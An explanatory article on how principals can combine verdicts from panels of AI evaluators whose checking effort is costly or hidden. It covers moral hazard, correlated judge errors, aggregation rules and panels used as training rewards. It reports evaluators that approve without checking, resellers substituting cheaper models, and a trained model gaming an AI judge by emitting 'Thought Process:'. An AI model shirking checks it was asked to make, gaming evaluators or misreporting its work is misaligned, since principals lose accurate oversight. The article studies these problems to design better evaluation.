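# Panels of AI evaluators with costly or hidden effort: how to combine their judgements

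## What does it mean for an AI evaluator's effort to be costly or hidden?

A panel of AI evaluators is a group that judges the same piece of work so that someone else can act on its combined answer. The evaluators may be language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, or people and companies who rely on them. Economists call whoever sets up the panel and relies on its decision the principal. Principals use panels to grade answers, moderate content and review software, usually because they have no easy way to find the right answer themselves. An evaluator can examine the work before reporting a verdict or report one without looking, and the principal may receive the same words either way. Economists have long studied how committees and contracts affect the care people take, and researchers have recently begun to study the same problem with language models.

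Suppose a company asks three models to review a change to its software. Each model answers "approve" or "reject", and the company adopts the change if at least two approve. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its paid review service, puts the average cost of a review at $15 to $25 and the average time at 20 minutes. In each review, several models read the change against the rest of the company's code, and a further step tests each suspected fault against what the code actually does. Three reviews of that kind would cost $45 to $75, but a model could write "Looks fine" without reading the change carefully.

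A quick review would often reach the same verdict as a careful one. Anthropic's launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports that its reviewers found something to flag in 31% of changes under 50 lines and nothing in the rest. It also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the system that verifies users' identities. The engineer responsible said afterwards that they would not have caught it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows why a principal might pay for careful reading even though it usually changes nothing.

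### What effort is and who pays for it

An evaluator checks when it makes the costly effort to examine an item, and it is idle when it answers without examining it. For a language model, checking can mean writing out more reasoning before the answer (measured in tokens, which are word fragments), calling outside tools, running tests or opening the documents that a piece of work cites. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) cautions against taking the word "effort" literally. The theory covers any action that helps one party and is privately costly for another to provide, so it applies to lawyers and doctors as well as factory workers. It can also apply to a model that doesn't feel tired, but someone must bear the cost, and it matters a great deal who does.

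In the simplest case, the principal runs the models and pays for the computing. One version of Anthropic's reviewer, for example, lets the user choose an effort level, and higher settings search more widely for faults. More effort raises the user's bill but is no loss to the model. A contractor who bills by the token can even gain by using more computing than the task needs, so a large bill is poor evidence of careful checking. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* that such billing rewards artificially long responses.

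A contractor who charges a fixed fee per verdict has the opposite incentive, since every token it saves is profit. It can cut the reasoning short, or run a cheaper model under the name of the one the principal paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists two likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, and a copy of the right model that stores its numbers at lower precision. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed a "fingerprint" test, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with the answers that known models give. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and unofficial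 resellers are probably riskier than an established evaluation company. Still, substitution is technically easy, and *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, observes that a provider who swaps models on only some requests leaves no sign of it in any single response.

The third case is a model whose developer trained it by scoring each verdict and subtracting a penalty for the tokens or time it took. Training makes behaviour that earned more reward more frequent. If checking raises the average score by less than it adds to the average penalty, training pushes the model towards answering without checking, much as a fixed fee pushes a contractor to skip checks. Whether current models check less for this reason is an empirical question.

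For people who rely on models, effort takes time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) defines zero effort for such a worker as submitting the AI's answer unchanged. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and the worker catches a fraction *q* of its errors, the worker's answers are right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). If the AI errs on 5% of items, an idle worker is right 95% of the time, and a diligent one who catches four in five errors is right 99% of the time. A principal who pays for diligence therefore has to detect it from a difference of four percentage points in accuracy.

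### Hidden effort and low ability

When the principal can observe costly effort, the problem is how much to spend on it. A company that runs its own three reviewers can set their effort level, log every file they open, and decide how much reading a given change deserves. Effort is hidden when the principal cannot observe or verify how much checking was done. If a contractor returns only the word "approve", the principal does not know whether any model read the change. A written justification is limited evidence of checking, because a language model can write a plausible paragraph about a file it never opened.

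Low effort is also easy to confuse with low ability. An evaluator may approve a faulty change because it did not examine the change, or because it did and failed to understand it. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, separate the two in a model of online workers who judge items as good or bad. Workers may differ in their maximum accuracy, which the principal need not know. A worker reaches that maximum only by putting in effort, and otherwise does no better than a coin flip. Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse selection and the problem of hidden effort moral hazard.

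The distinction between ability and effort matters in practice because an entrance test checks only ability. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit an executive at the online education company Udacity with an example from courses in which students grade each other's work. Students may grade carefully on the screening assignments that qualify them as graders, but may not keep doing so on real homework. A benchmark score for a language model has the same weakness, because it records only what the model achieved under test conditions. Model substitution involves both problems. The principal gets verdicts from a less able evaluator because the contractor secretly chose to use one, and testing the advertised model more thoroughly would not reveal this.

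### Moral hazard, alone and in a team

Moral hazard arises when one party takes an action that is costly to it and that the other party can observe only imperfectly. In Holmström's basic model, a worker chooses an effort *e*, and the principal sees only a result *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* stands for luck and measurement error. Without *ε*, the principal could solve the problem by paying a fixed wage whenever the result reached the level that proper effort produces, and nothing otherwise. With *ε*, a diligent worker may produce a bad result and an idle worker a good one. Pay that depends on results therefore makes the worker's income uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that.

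*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) describes a further problem that arises in groups. Suppose that three people share their output equally, and that an extra hour of work by one of them would add $9 to the total but cost that person the equivalent of $5 in effort. The team as a whole would gain from the hour, but the worker would receive only $3 of the $9 and so does not work it. Holmström showed that when individual efforts are hidden and the members must divide the whole output among themselves, in general no sharing rule, equal or unequal, leads everyone to choose the efficient effort, which is the effort that maximizes total output minus everyone's costs.

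*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives a proof that can be explained without mathematics. If output falls a dollar short of the efficient level and nobody can tell who held back, the rule must cut everyone's pay. Each person's cut must be at least the value of the effort they would have saved by causing the shortfall alone. At the efficient level, that effort is worth almost exactly the output lost, about a dollar (if it were worth more or less, some other level of effort would have been better). With three members, the cuts must therefore add up to about three dollars, but a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produced can cut total pay by only one dollar.

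A team can avoid this problem by not paying out everything it produces. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus somewhat larger than their cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Some money is always left over, and Holmström saw this as a role for a principal outside the team, who keeps the remainder. The result holds "generally" and not always because there are other exceptions. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, efficient sharing is typically possible when the team's output has enough separately measurable parts. By the paper's formula, two parts are enough for three members who each choose a single level of effort. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a contract that punishes all but one member after a bad result can sometimes get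 members who dislike risk to put in the efficient level of effort.

A principal who buys verdicts is better placed than Holmström's partners in one respect, because it stands outside the team and does not have to pay out a fixed sum. It is worse off in another, because the theorem assumes that everyone can see the team's output and that the output depends on effort alone. The principal of a panel often never learns whether the decision was right, and even careful evaluators make mistakes. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that harsh collective penalties stop working once luck affects the outcome.

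The gap between private and shared benefit still arises with language models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns it into a text game. A model can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or forgo that reward and pay a fee to look up a hidden danger that threatens another model's decision. In the two-player version, avoiding the danger is worth 1 to the pair. If the fee is 0.20, the model that looks gives up 0.55 in total, so the pair comes out ahead. But if that model receives only half of the team's gain, it gets 0.50 and would do better by answering its own question.

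### Two kinds of evaluator

The remedy for idleness depends on what the evaluator stands to gain. A shared-goal evaluator gains when the panel's decision is right, whichever members made it so. Examples are an engineer who will have to maintain the software and a model whose training reward depended on the panel's final decision. Checking helps such an evaluator only if its vote is pivotal, meaning that changing the vote would change the decision. In a panel of three that decides by majority, a member's vote is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree. A member can free-ride, which means staying idle because it expects the others' checking to be enough for a correct decision. A principal can influence a shared-goal evaluator through the size of the panel, the voting rule and what the members know about each other's verdicts, because all of these affect how often a vote is pivotal.

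An outcome-neutral evaluator cares only about its own payment or reward and how much effort it makes. Dasgupta and Ghosh's online workers are outcome-neutral, as is a contractor on a flat fee with no reputation to protect. Such evaluators don't care whether their votes change the panel's decision, so on a flat fee they make no effort under any voting rule. They work only if their payment or reward depends on what they report.

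Many real evaluators are a mixture of the two types. A contractor on a flat fee may still want the contract renewed, and the models in Malenfant's game earn separate rewards for their own tasks and for the team's success. For a language model, the two labels describe which consequences it responds to because of its training or instructions, and a principal who did not train the model may have to run experiments to find out.

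### A running example

A small numerical example lets us compare panel designs. An item is either sound or faulty, with a prior probability of one half for each. An evaluator that checks the item receives a private signal, its own finding about the item, which is right with probability 0.7 (the signal's accuracy). An idle evaluator guesses and is right with probability 0.5. A right decision is worth 1 to each shared-goal member and a wrong one is worth 0. Checking costs *c*, in the same units.

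A single evaluator who decides alone raises the chance of a right decision from 0.5 to 0.7 by checking, so it checks whenever *c* is below 0.2. If it instead sits on a panel of three that decides by majority, and the other two check, its vote changes the outcome only when they disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Checking therefore gains it 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084. The panel is right 78.4% of the time if all three check and 70% if the third guesses, which is no better than one evaluator who checks alone.

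The extra 8.4 percentage points are worth 0.084 to each of the three members, or 0.252 in total. If checking costs 0.1, the third member's checking benefits the panel as a whole but leaves the third member worse off. Holmström's teams have the same gap, except that panel members do not have to divide the value of a right decision, since each enjoys all of it. The member who bears the cost of checking still receives only a third of the total benefit.

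If the three members are outcome-neutral and receive a flat fee, all of them stay idle whenever effort has any cost, and the panel is right half the time. Suppose the principal later learns the true answer to one item and finds that one evaluator got it wrong. An idle evaluator is wrong with probability 0.5 and a careful one with probability 0.3. If the principal initially thought the evaluator was equally likely to be idle or careful, the probability that it was idle is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, which is weak grounds for withholding a fee. Penalising the whole panel for each wrong decision would be similarly unfair, since three careful members still decide wrongly 21.6% of the time.

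The example assumes that idle members guess independently and at random. Two idle members then disagree half the time, so the third gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by checking. Idle reviewers of software might instead all say "looks fine". If either answer is equally likely to be correct, each reviewer would still be right half the time. But two members who always approve would decide every vote, so the third would make no difference even if it read the whole change and found the fault.

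## How should verdicts be combined if everyone's effort is taken as given?

If the way the principal counts votes can't change how accurate each member is, combining the verdicts is a purely statistical problem. The statistically best rule picks the decision most likely to be right given those verdicts. Real members may check more or less depending on how the principal will count their votes, so the figures below are benchmarks for what a panel could achieve with fixed effort, not forecasts.

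The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance *p* of choosing the right one, *p* is above one half, and the voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate with every pair of voters added (pairs avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows.

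In the running example, three members who check reach the right decision 78.4% of the time. That figure is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The same calculation for larger panels gives:

| Members who check | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |

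Adding two members to a panel of one raises accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, but adding two to a panel of seven raises it by only 2.7. The theorem also works in reverse when members are worse than chance: if nine members are each right 30% of the time, their majority is right only 9.9% of the time. A simple majority also gives idle members a full vote, so if two members who guess at random join three who check, accuracy falls from 78.4% to 72.1%.

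### Weighting members by their accuracy

A principal who knows how accurate each member is can do better than a simple majority vote. Suppose an item is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a member with accuracy *p* calls it sound. The member would do this with probability *p* if the item were sound and 1 − *p* if it were faulty. By Bayes's rule, the verdict multiplies the odds that the item is sound by *p*/(1 − *p*). If members err independently, the principal can multiply the odds by one such factor for each member. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the principal gives each verdict a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and chooses the side with the larger total.

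Accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. An idle member who guesses at random gets a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The two weaker members' combined weight of 1.25 is less than the strongest member's, so the best rule always follows the strongest member and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of the same three is right 83.4% of the time. The weaker members still affect how confident the principal should be. The strongest member's answer is right with probability 0.97 if both weaker members agree with it and 0.72 if both disagree.

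The prior is one more term in the sum. If 90% of software changes are sound, the principal starts with 2.20 in favour of "sound". Two rejections from members with accuracy 0.7 add up to 1.69, which is too little to overturn the prior, but a third brings the total to 2.54, which is enough.

Weighting members by plain accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. An idle reviewer who approves everything would be right on 90% of these changes, and the formula would give it the same weight as a careful member with accuracy 0.9. But its approvals are no evidence that a change is sound, because it approves faulty changes too. The remedy is to record two numbers for each member, the share of sound items it approves and the share of faulty items it approves. An approval then adds the logarithm of the ratio of the first share to the second. For a reviewer who always approves,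 both shares are 1, so its approval adds nothing.

Hidden effort also makes it hard to weight verdicts correctly. A member who checks a random half of the items and guesses on the rest is right 60% of the time overall, which gives it a weight of 0.41. Its verdicts should have a weight of 0.85 when it checked and 0 when it guessed, but the principal can't tell which are which. Any single weight gives the guesses too much influence and the checked verdicts too little.

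### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The weights require accuracies, and a principal who uses a panel often has no right answers from which to calculate them. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates accuracies from the verdicts alone. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025), in *SkillAggregation*, apply it to language models that judge yes-or-no questions. For sound and faulty items, it works as follows:

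1. Start with a guess at two numbers for every member: the chance that it recognises a sound item and the chance that it recognises a faulty one. Sun and colleagues draw these at random between 0.5 and 1.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and use Bayes's rule to work out the probability that each item is sound, given the verdicts on it.
3. Use those probabilities to estimate each member's two numbers again. An item that is sound with probability 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a sound item and one-tenth of a faulty one.
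4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing, then give each item its more probable answer.

To see why this can work, suppose three members, A, B and C, judge 100 items. They all agree on 60, C alone dissents on 30, and A and B each dissent alone on 5. For simplicity, each member has a single accuracy, initially estimated at 0.7. A unanimous verdict is then right with probability 0.93 and a two-to-one verdict with probability 0.70. Averaging the probability that each member's verdicts are right gives new accuracy estimates of 0.82 for A and B and 0.72 for C. Repeating the calculation with these estimates gives 0.90 for A and B and 0.69 for C. C comes out as the least reliable because it dissents alone most often.

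That conclusion depends on the assumption that members err independently. Suppose instead that C reads the code, but A and B don't and reject any change longer than 200 lines. A and B would agree on every item, so the method would rate them as accurate and rate C lower for disagreeing with them. The method uses only agreement, so it cannot be used to tell whether two members agree because they are right or because they took the same shortcut.

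Sun and colleagues' SkillAggregation also uses the content of each item. A small language model (GPT-2, with 117 million parameters) reads each question and produces a probability for each answer. Training adjusts this model and two skill numbers for each judge to predict the judges' verdicts. A penalty keeps overconfident judges from having too much influence. The final answer comes from Bayes's rule, with the model's probability as the prior and the judges' verdicts as the evidence. In one version the skill numbers also vary with the question, so a judge can count for more on some topics than on others. That version could in principle detect that a judge is careless about long documents, but it could not detect carelessness that occurs at random.

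The authors tested this version with up to ten models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 81.1% at spotting invented facts in dialogue, from 67.5% to 68.8% at recognising truthful answers, and from 63.9% to 64.4% at predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Dawid and Skene's method gained less on the first two tasks and slightly more on the third. Much of the gain on dialogue seems to come from the reader's own ability, since the same reader reached 78.8% by itself when trained only to imitate the majority's verdicts. On truthful answers, one of the eight judges scored 69.8% alone, above the 68.8% that the method reached by combining all eight, although a principal without labels would not have known which judge to pick. The authors also used 250 labelled items to tune the method and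 a few to remove judges that did no better than guessing, so it isn't wholly free of labels.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem, the log-odds weights and Dawid and Skene's method all assume independent errors. Errors are correlated when evaluators go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance. This can happen because the models learned from similar data, because the same misleading comment in the code fools them all, or because they are idle and fall back on the same default answer. Members can also conform when they see each other's verdicts, which a principal can prevent by keeping the verdicts private.

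A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If *n* independent votes each have variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The panel's average is therefore as noisy as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, which is called the effective number of votes. Nine judges with *ρ* = 0.4 have 9/4.2, or about 2.1, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/*ρ*, which is 2.5 here.

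In the running example, suppose that all the members who check receive one shared signal on 40% of items and separate signals on the rest. Any two members' errors then have a correlation of 0.4. A majority of nine is right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.901, or 0.82, compared with 0.90 if all signals were separate. Even an unlimited panel could not exceed 0.88, because on the shared items it is no more accurate than one member.

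The effective number of votes measures how much the members' verdicts repeat one another, not how accurate they are. Nine members who each toss a fair coin have nine effective votes and no information about the item. A principal also cannot find the panel's accuracy by putting the effective number into Condorcet's theorem. Three independent members would be right 78% of the time, but the panel in this example is right 82% of the time with fewer than three effective votes.

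*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among real models. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three collections in which 100 people had labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. The most common human label counted as the right answer. The models also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

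For comparison, Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently. For the three human-labelled collections, the simulation also included differences in how hard the items were.

| Test set | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
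| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the independent panel, and on three of the four test sets it did worse than the best single judge. On MNLI, five judges had on average 1.96 effective votes, and the last four added only 0.22. Extending the formula to an unlimited number of judges gives a ceiling of about 2.3 to 3.1 effective votes, depending on the test set. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

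Using judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs on MNLI combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step, which takes more computing, raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. But longer reasoning is only one form of checking, and a judge comparing two sentences has no files to open or tests to run. Kohli notes that correlation may be different in tasks such as code review.

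Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, about 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was even higher on RewardBench, which does not rely on a vote among annotators.

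Kohli also tested whether better weights could make up the lost accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy, measured against the right answers, raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points and left the other sets unchanged. No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap on any test set. A method that used the measured correlations to choose weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

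*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its method assumes that judges' scores reflect both the true quality of an answer and shared influences, such as a preference for length or a certain style, and it separates the two without labels. Across 12 public benchmarks it reduced error by up to 26.8%. This figure is closer to Kohli's than it appears, because the two studies measure improvement differently. The unstable weighting that closed 20.6% of Kohli's gap on RewardBench also cut the panel's error from 7.3% to 5.9%, a reduction of about a fifth. But 26.8% is CARE's best case, and Kohli argues, without testing it, that such methods face the same limit. Success probably depends on whether the shared influence produces a recognisable pattern in the scores, since reweighting the judges' approvals cannot reveal a bug that they all missed for the same reason.

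Safety schemes in which AI models monitor one another raise the same problem. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question what precise definition of independence such schemes need.

### How many labelled items does a panel need?

Estimating even one member's accuracy takes a fair number of items with known right answers. If a member is right on 70 of 100 such items, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, and its weight anywhere from 0.45 to 1.32.

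With enough labels, the principal could do without weights and the assumption of independence. It would keep a table with one row for every possible pattern of verdicts and record how often items with that pattern turned out to be sound. Such a table can capture any relationship among the judges, for example that approval from both A and B means no more than approval from A alone. But the table grows quickly as judges are added. Three judges who answer yes or no produce 8 patterns and seven produce 128, so 200 labelled items would leave fewer than two per row on average and many rows empty. A weighted sum for seven judges requires estimating only seven weights and a constant.

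In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple weighting with the full table, using seven judges on four benchmarks. Simple weighting had a lower average squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of benchmark and label budget. In 11 of the 20, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The full table had lower error on artificial data designed so that the right answer depended on a joint pattern of six judges' verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the patterns that occurred.

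The number of labels a panel needs therefore varies. For a full table, it grows roughly in line with the number of verdict patterns, which doubles with every yes-or-no judge. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the principal needs some labels to fit the weights, others to decide which judges to include, and a separate set to compare the candidate panels fairly. Adding a judge can make a panel worse because there are too few labels to learn how much weight the judge's verdicts deserve.

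### Letting one member block a verdict

A majority is the natural rule when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Often they are not, since approving a faulty change may do far more harm than sending a sound one back for another look. To minimise expected harm, the principal should approve an item only if the odds that it is sound exceed the harm of a wrong approval divided by the harm of a wrong rejection. In the running example, with an even prior, those odds are 12.7 to 1 after three approvals and 2.3 to 1 after two approvals and one rejection. A majority is therefore the right rule if a wrong approval is up to 2.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Between 2.3 and 12.7 times, the principal should require unanimity. Three members who check then stop 97.3% of faulty items instead of 78.4%, but they approve only 34.3% of sound ones.

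*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested a veto of this kind in fact-checking. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) read each claim with evidence that human annotators had collected, then judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Of the 285 claims, 150 had conflicting evidence, 35 had insufficient evidence and 100 were clearly supported or refuted. Under majority voting, the panel judged 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence to be simply supported or refuted.

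The alternative rule allowed the panel to call a claim supported or refuted only if no judge reported a conflict. This veto raised the share of conflicting claims that the panel recognised from 0.773 to 0.893, but lowered accuracy on the 100 clear claims from 0.780 to 0.670. The veto helped because the majority had sometimes outvoted a judge who declined to choose a side, as it did in 13 of its 27 mistaken verdicts with a complete set of votes. The other 14 were unanimous, so no rule could have used dissent to correct them.

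Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how common conflicts are. In Xu's sample, it recognised about 18 more conflicts and lost 11 correct verdicts on clear claims, but more than half of the claims in that sample were conflicting by design. In the development set from which Xu drew all the clear claims, only 38 of 500 claims have conflicting evidence and 427 are clear. If the same rates held there, the veto would recognise about 5 more conflicts and lose about 47 correct verdicts, so it would be justified only if a missed conflict were roughly ten times as harmful as a lost verdict. The labels are also uncertain, because Xu planned an independent human review of the conflicting claims but did not complete it.

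### Panels as a training reward

Some principals use a panel's verdicts to train another model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several answers to the same question, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The verifier can be a set of software tests, a language model or a panel.

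The verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it approves a correct answer, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it approves a wrong one. If a fraction *b* of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward is (1 − *b*) × TPR + *b* × FPR. Correct answers receive an average reward of TPR, which is *b* × (TPR − FPR) above the overall average. Wrong answers receive an average of FPR, which is (1 − *b*) × (TPR − FPR) below it. Both gaps scale with TPR − FPR, called Youden's index or *J*, so *J* determines how strongly training favours correct answers.

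An idle evaluator does not examine the answer, so it approves correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and its *J* is zero whether it approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. An evaluator from the running example who checks every answer has a *J* of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one who checks a random half of the answers has a *J* of 0.2. A majority of three who all check has a *J* of 0.57. If two of the three toss coins instead, *J* falls to 0.2, half of what the member who checks would provide alone. If those two approve everything, they form a majority on every answer and *J* is zero.

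In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences for GRPO, a widely used training method that also divides each reward difference by the spread of rewards in the group. In their model, wrong answers disappear over time if *J* is positive, become more common if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. They then trained a small model on Python programming tasks while deliberately corrupting the test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below.

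The theory implies that if *J* is positive, a poor verifier only delays learning, but in practice training stops when the budget runs out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that the programming model in Rad's experiment finished with a score of 20.8 under clean rewards. At *J* = 0.3, it finished with 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals. They also describe an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than when it started, even though such judges would normally have a positive *J*.

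One reason is that the formula treats errors as random, while a model in training can learn to cause them. Suppose an idle evaluator approves any answer with tidy formatting. If 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones are tidy at first, its *J* is 0.2 and training appears to work. But training rewards tidiness, and once the model formats everything neatly, the evaluator approves every answer and *J* is zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with phrases suggesting careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

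Errors that the model cannot learn to cause do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with software tests that naturally let some wrong programs pass. *J* remained positive, and wrong solutions did not become more common during training. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where the authors could have predicted the problem by examining the tests beforehand. Nobody has yet shown whether combining judges protects against errors that a model can exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested CARE or the weighting methods Kohli examined inside reinforcement learning by September 2026.

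## Do AI evaluators check less when checking costs them something?

Some language models check less as the price of checking rises, at least in games where the prompt states the price, but others keep checking at a loss. The clearest evidence comes from Malenfant's game of moral hazard, which puts a price on checking and records whether a model checked. Three other studies report behaviour that looks like idleness but could have other causes.

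### A game with a price on checking

Malenfant's game gives each player a decision with several options. Every option has a visible value, but one of them is secretly unsafe. In one example, the first player's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8. The player cannot discover this alone, because only the other player can look it up. A two-player round has three steps:

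1. Each player either answers a simple question about its own options, for a reward of 0.35, or pays a fee to look up the other player's unsafe option.
2. A player who looked can post an anonymous warning on a public board.
3. Each player reads the board and picks an option. A right choice earns that player 0.15, and if both choose correctly, each normally receives another 0.50.

The lookup plays the part of checking.

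In the first experiment, the other player followed a script, so the team succeeded if the tested model looked and failed if it didn't. Malenfant varied the fee and the tested model's share of the team reward, which totalled 1. A model that maximizes only its own reward should look when its share is above the fee plus the 0.35 it gives up. With a fee of 0.10, for example, it should start looking once its share passes 45%.

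Five models made 3,015 decisions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between looking and not looking close to the predicted share at all nine fees, with mean errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Sol never looked when looking would have left it 0.05 worse off, looked 68.9% of the time when both choices had the same payoff, and always looked when that left it 0.05 better off. Nemotron switched almost as sharply, looking in none of the 405 decisions just below the switching point and in 404 of the 405 just above it.

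Anthropic's Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the decisions where looking reduced its own reward, compared with 46.3% for Opus. Opus's figure is surprising given its small average error. Opus looked only 14.8% of the time just below the switching point, so it must have looked more often in other cases where looking reduced its reward, and in most of those the reduction was presumably larger. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 looked more than half the time whatever the terms, though more often when its share was high.

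Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these exceptions. On separate questions about which choice paid more, four of the models were right every time and Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other player away from the unsafe option. A model can evidently understand that checking doesn't pay and check anyway. Malenfant also notes that a model may do less of the checking the team needs if it follows its own payoff more faithfully.

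### What happens without a script

Malenfant also ran the whole game with no scripted partner, so a lookup was useful only if the other stages worked too. With the original fee of 0.10, two players get 0.55 each if both look and 0.35 each if both answer their own questions. If only one looks, that player loses 0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. A player therefore does better by looking only if its partner is at least 90% likely to look too.

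When the fee is above 0.15, a self-interested player does better by answering its own question, even if its partner is certain to look. Yet for fees up to 0.30, both players would be better off if both looked. The table gives the percentage of opportunities in which each model looked.

| Fee | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 4.4 |
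| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 13.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| Fable 5 | 55.6 | 26.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

All five looked less as the fee rose. Sol kept looking in at least 70% of cases up to a fee of 0.30, well past the point where self-interest alone would have stopped it, and then almost stopped looking. The figures for Muse and Nemotron are harder to interpret because both often broke the game's format, and the scoring counts a garbled first move as a decision not to look. Muse's share of fully valid play fell from 72.2% to 3.3% over the same range of fees, and it never earned the reward for answering its own question, so its decline is partly a failure to play the game at all.

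Fable's row is the most surprising. In the scripted test, Fable nearly always looked even when looking meant a loss, but here it had almost stopped by a fee of 0.15. Perhaps it doubted that its partner would do its part, whereas the script had guaranteed that a lookup would help.

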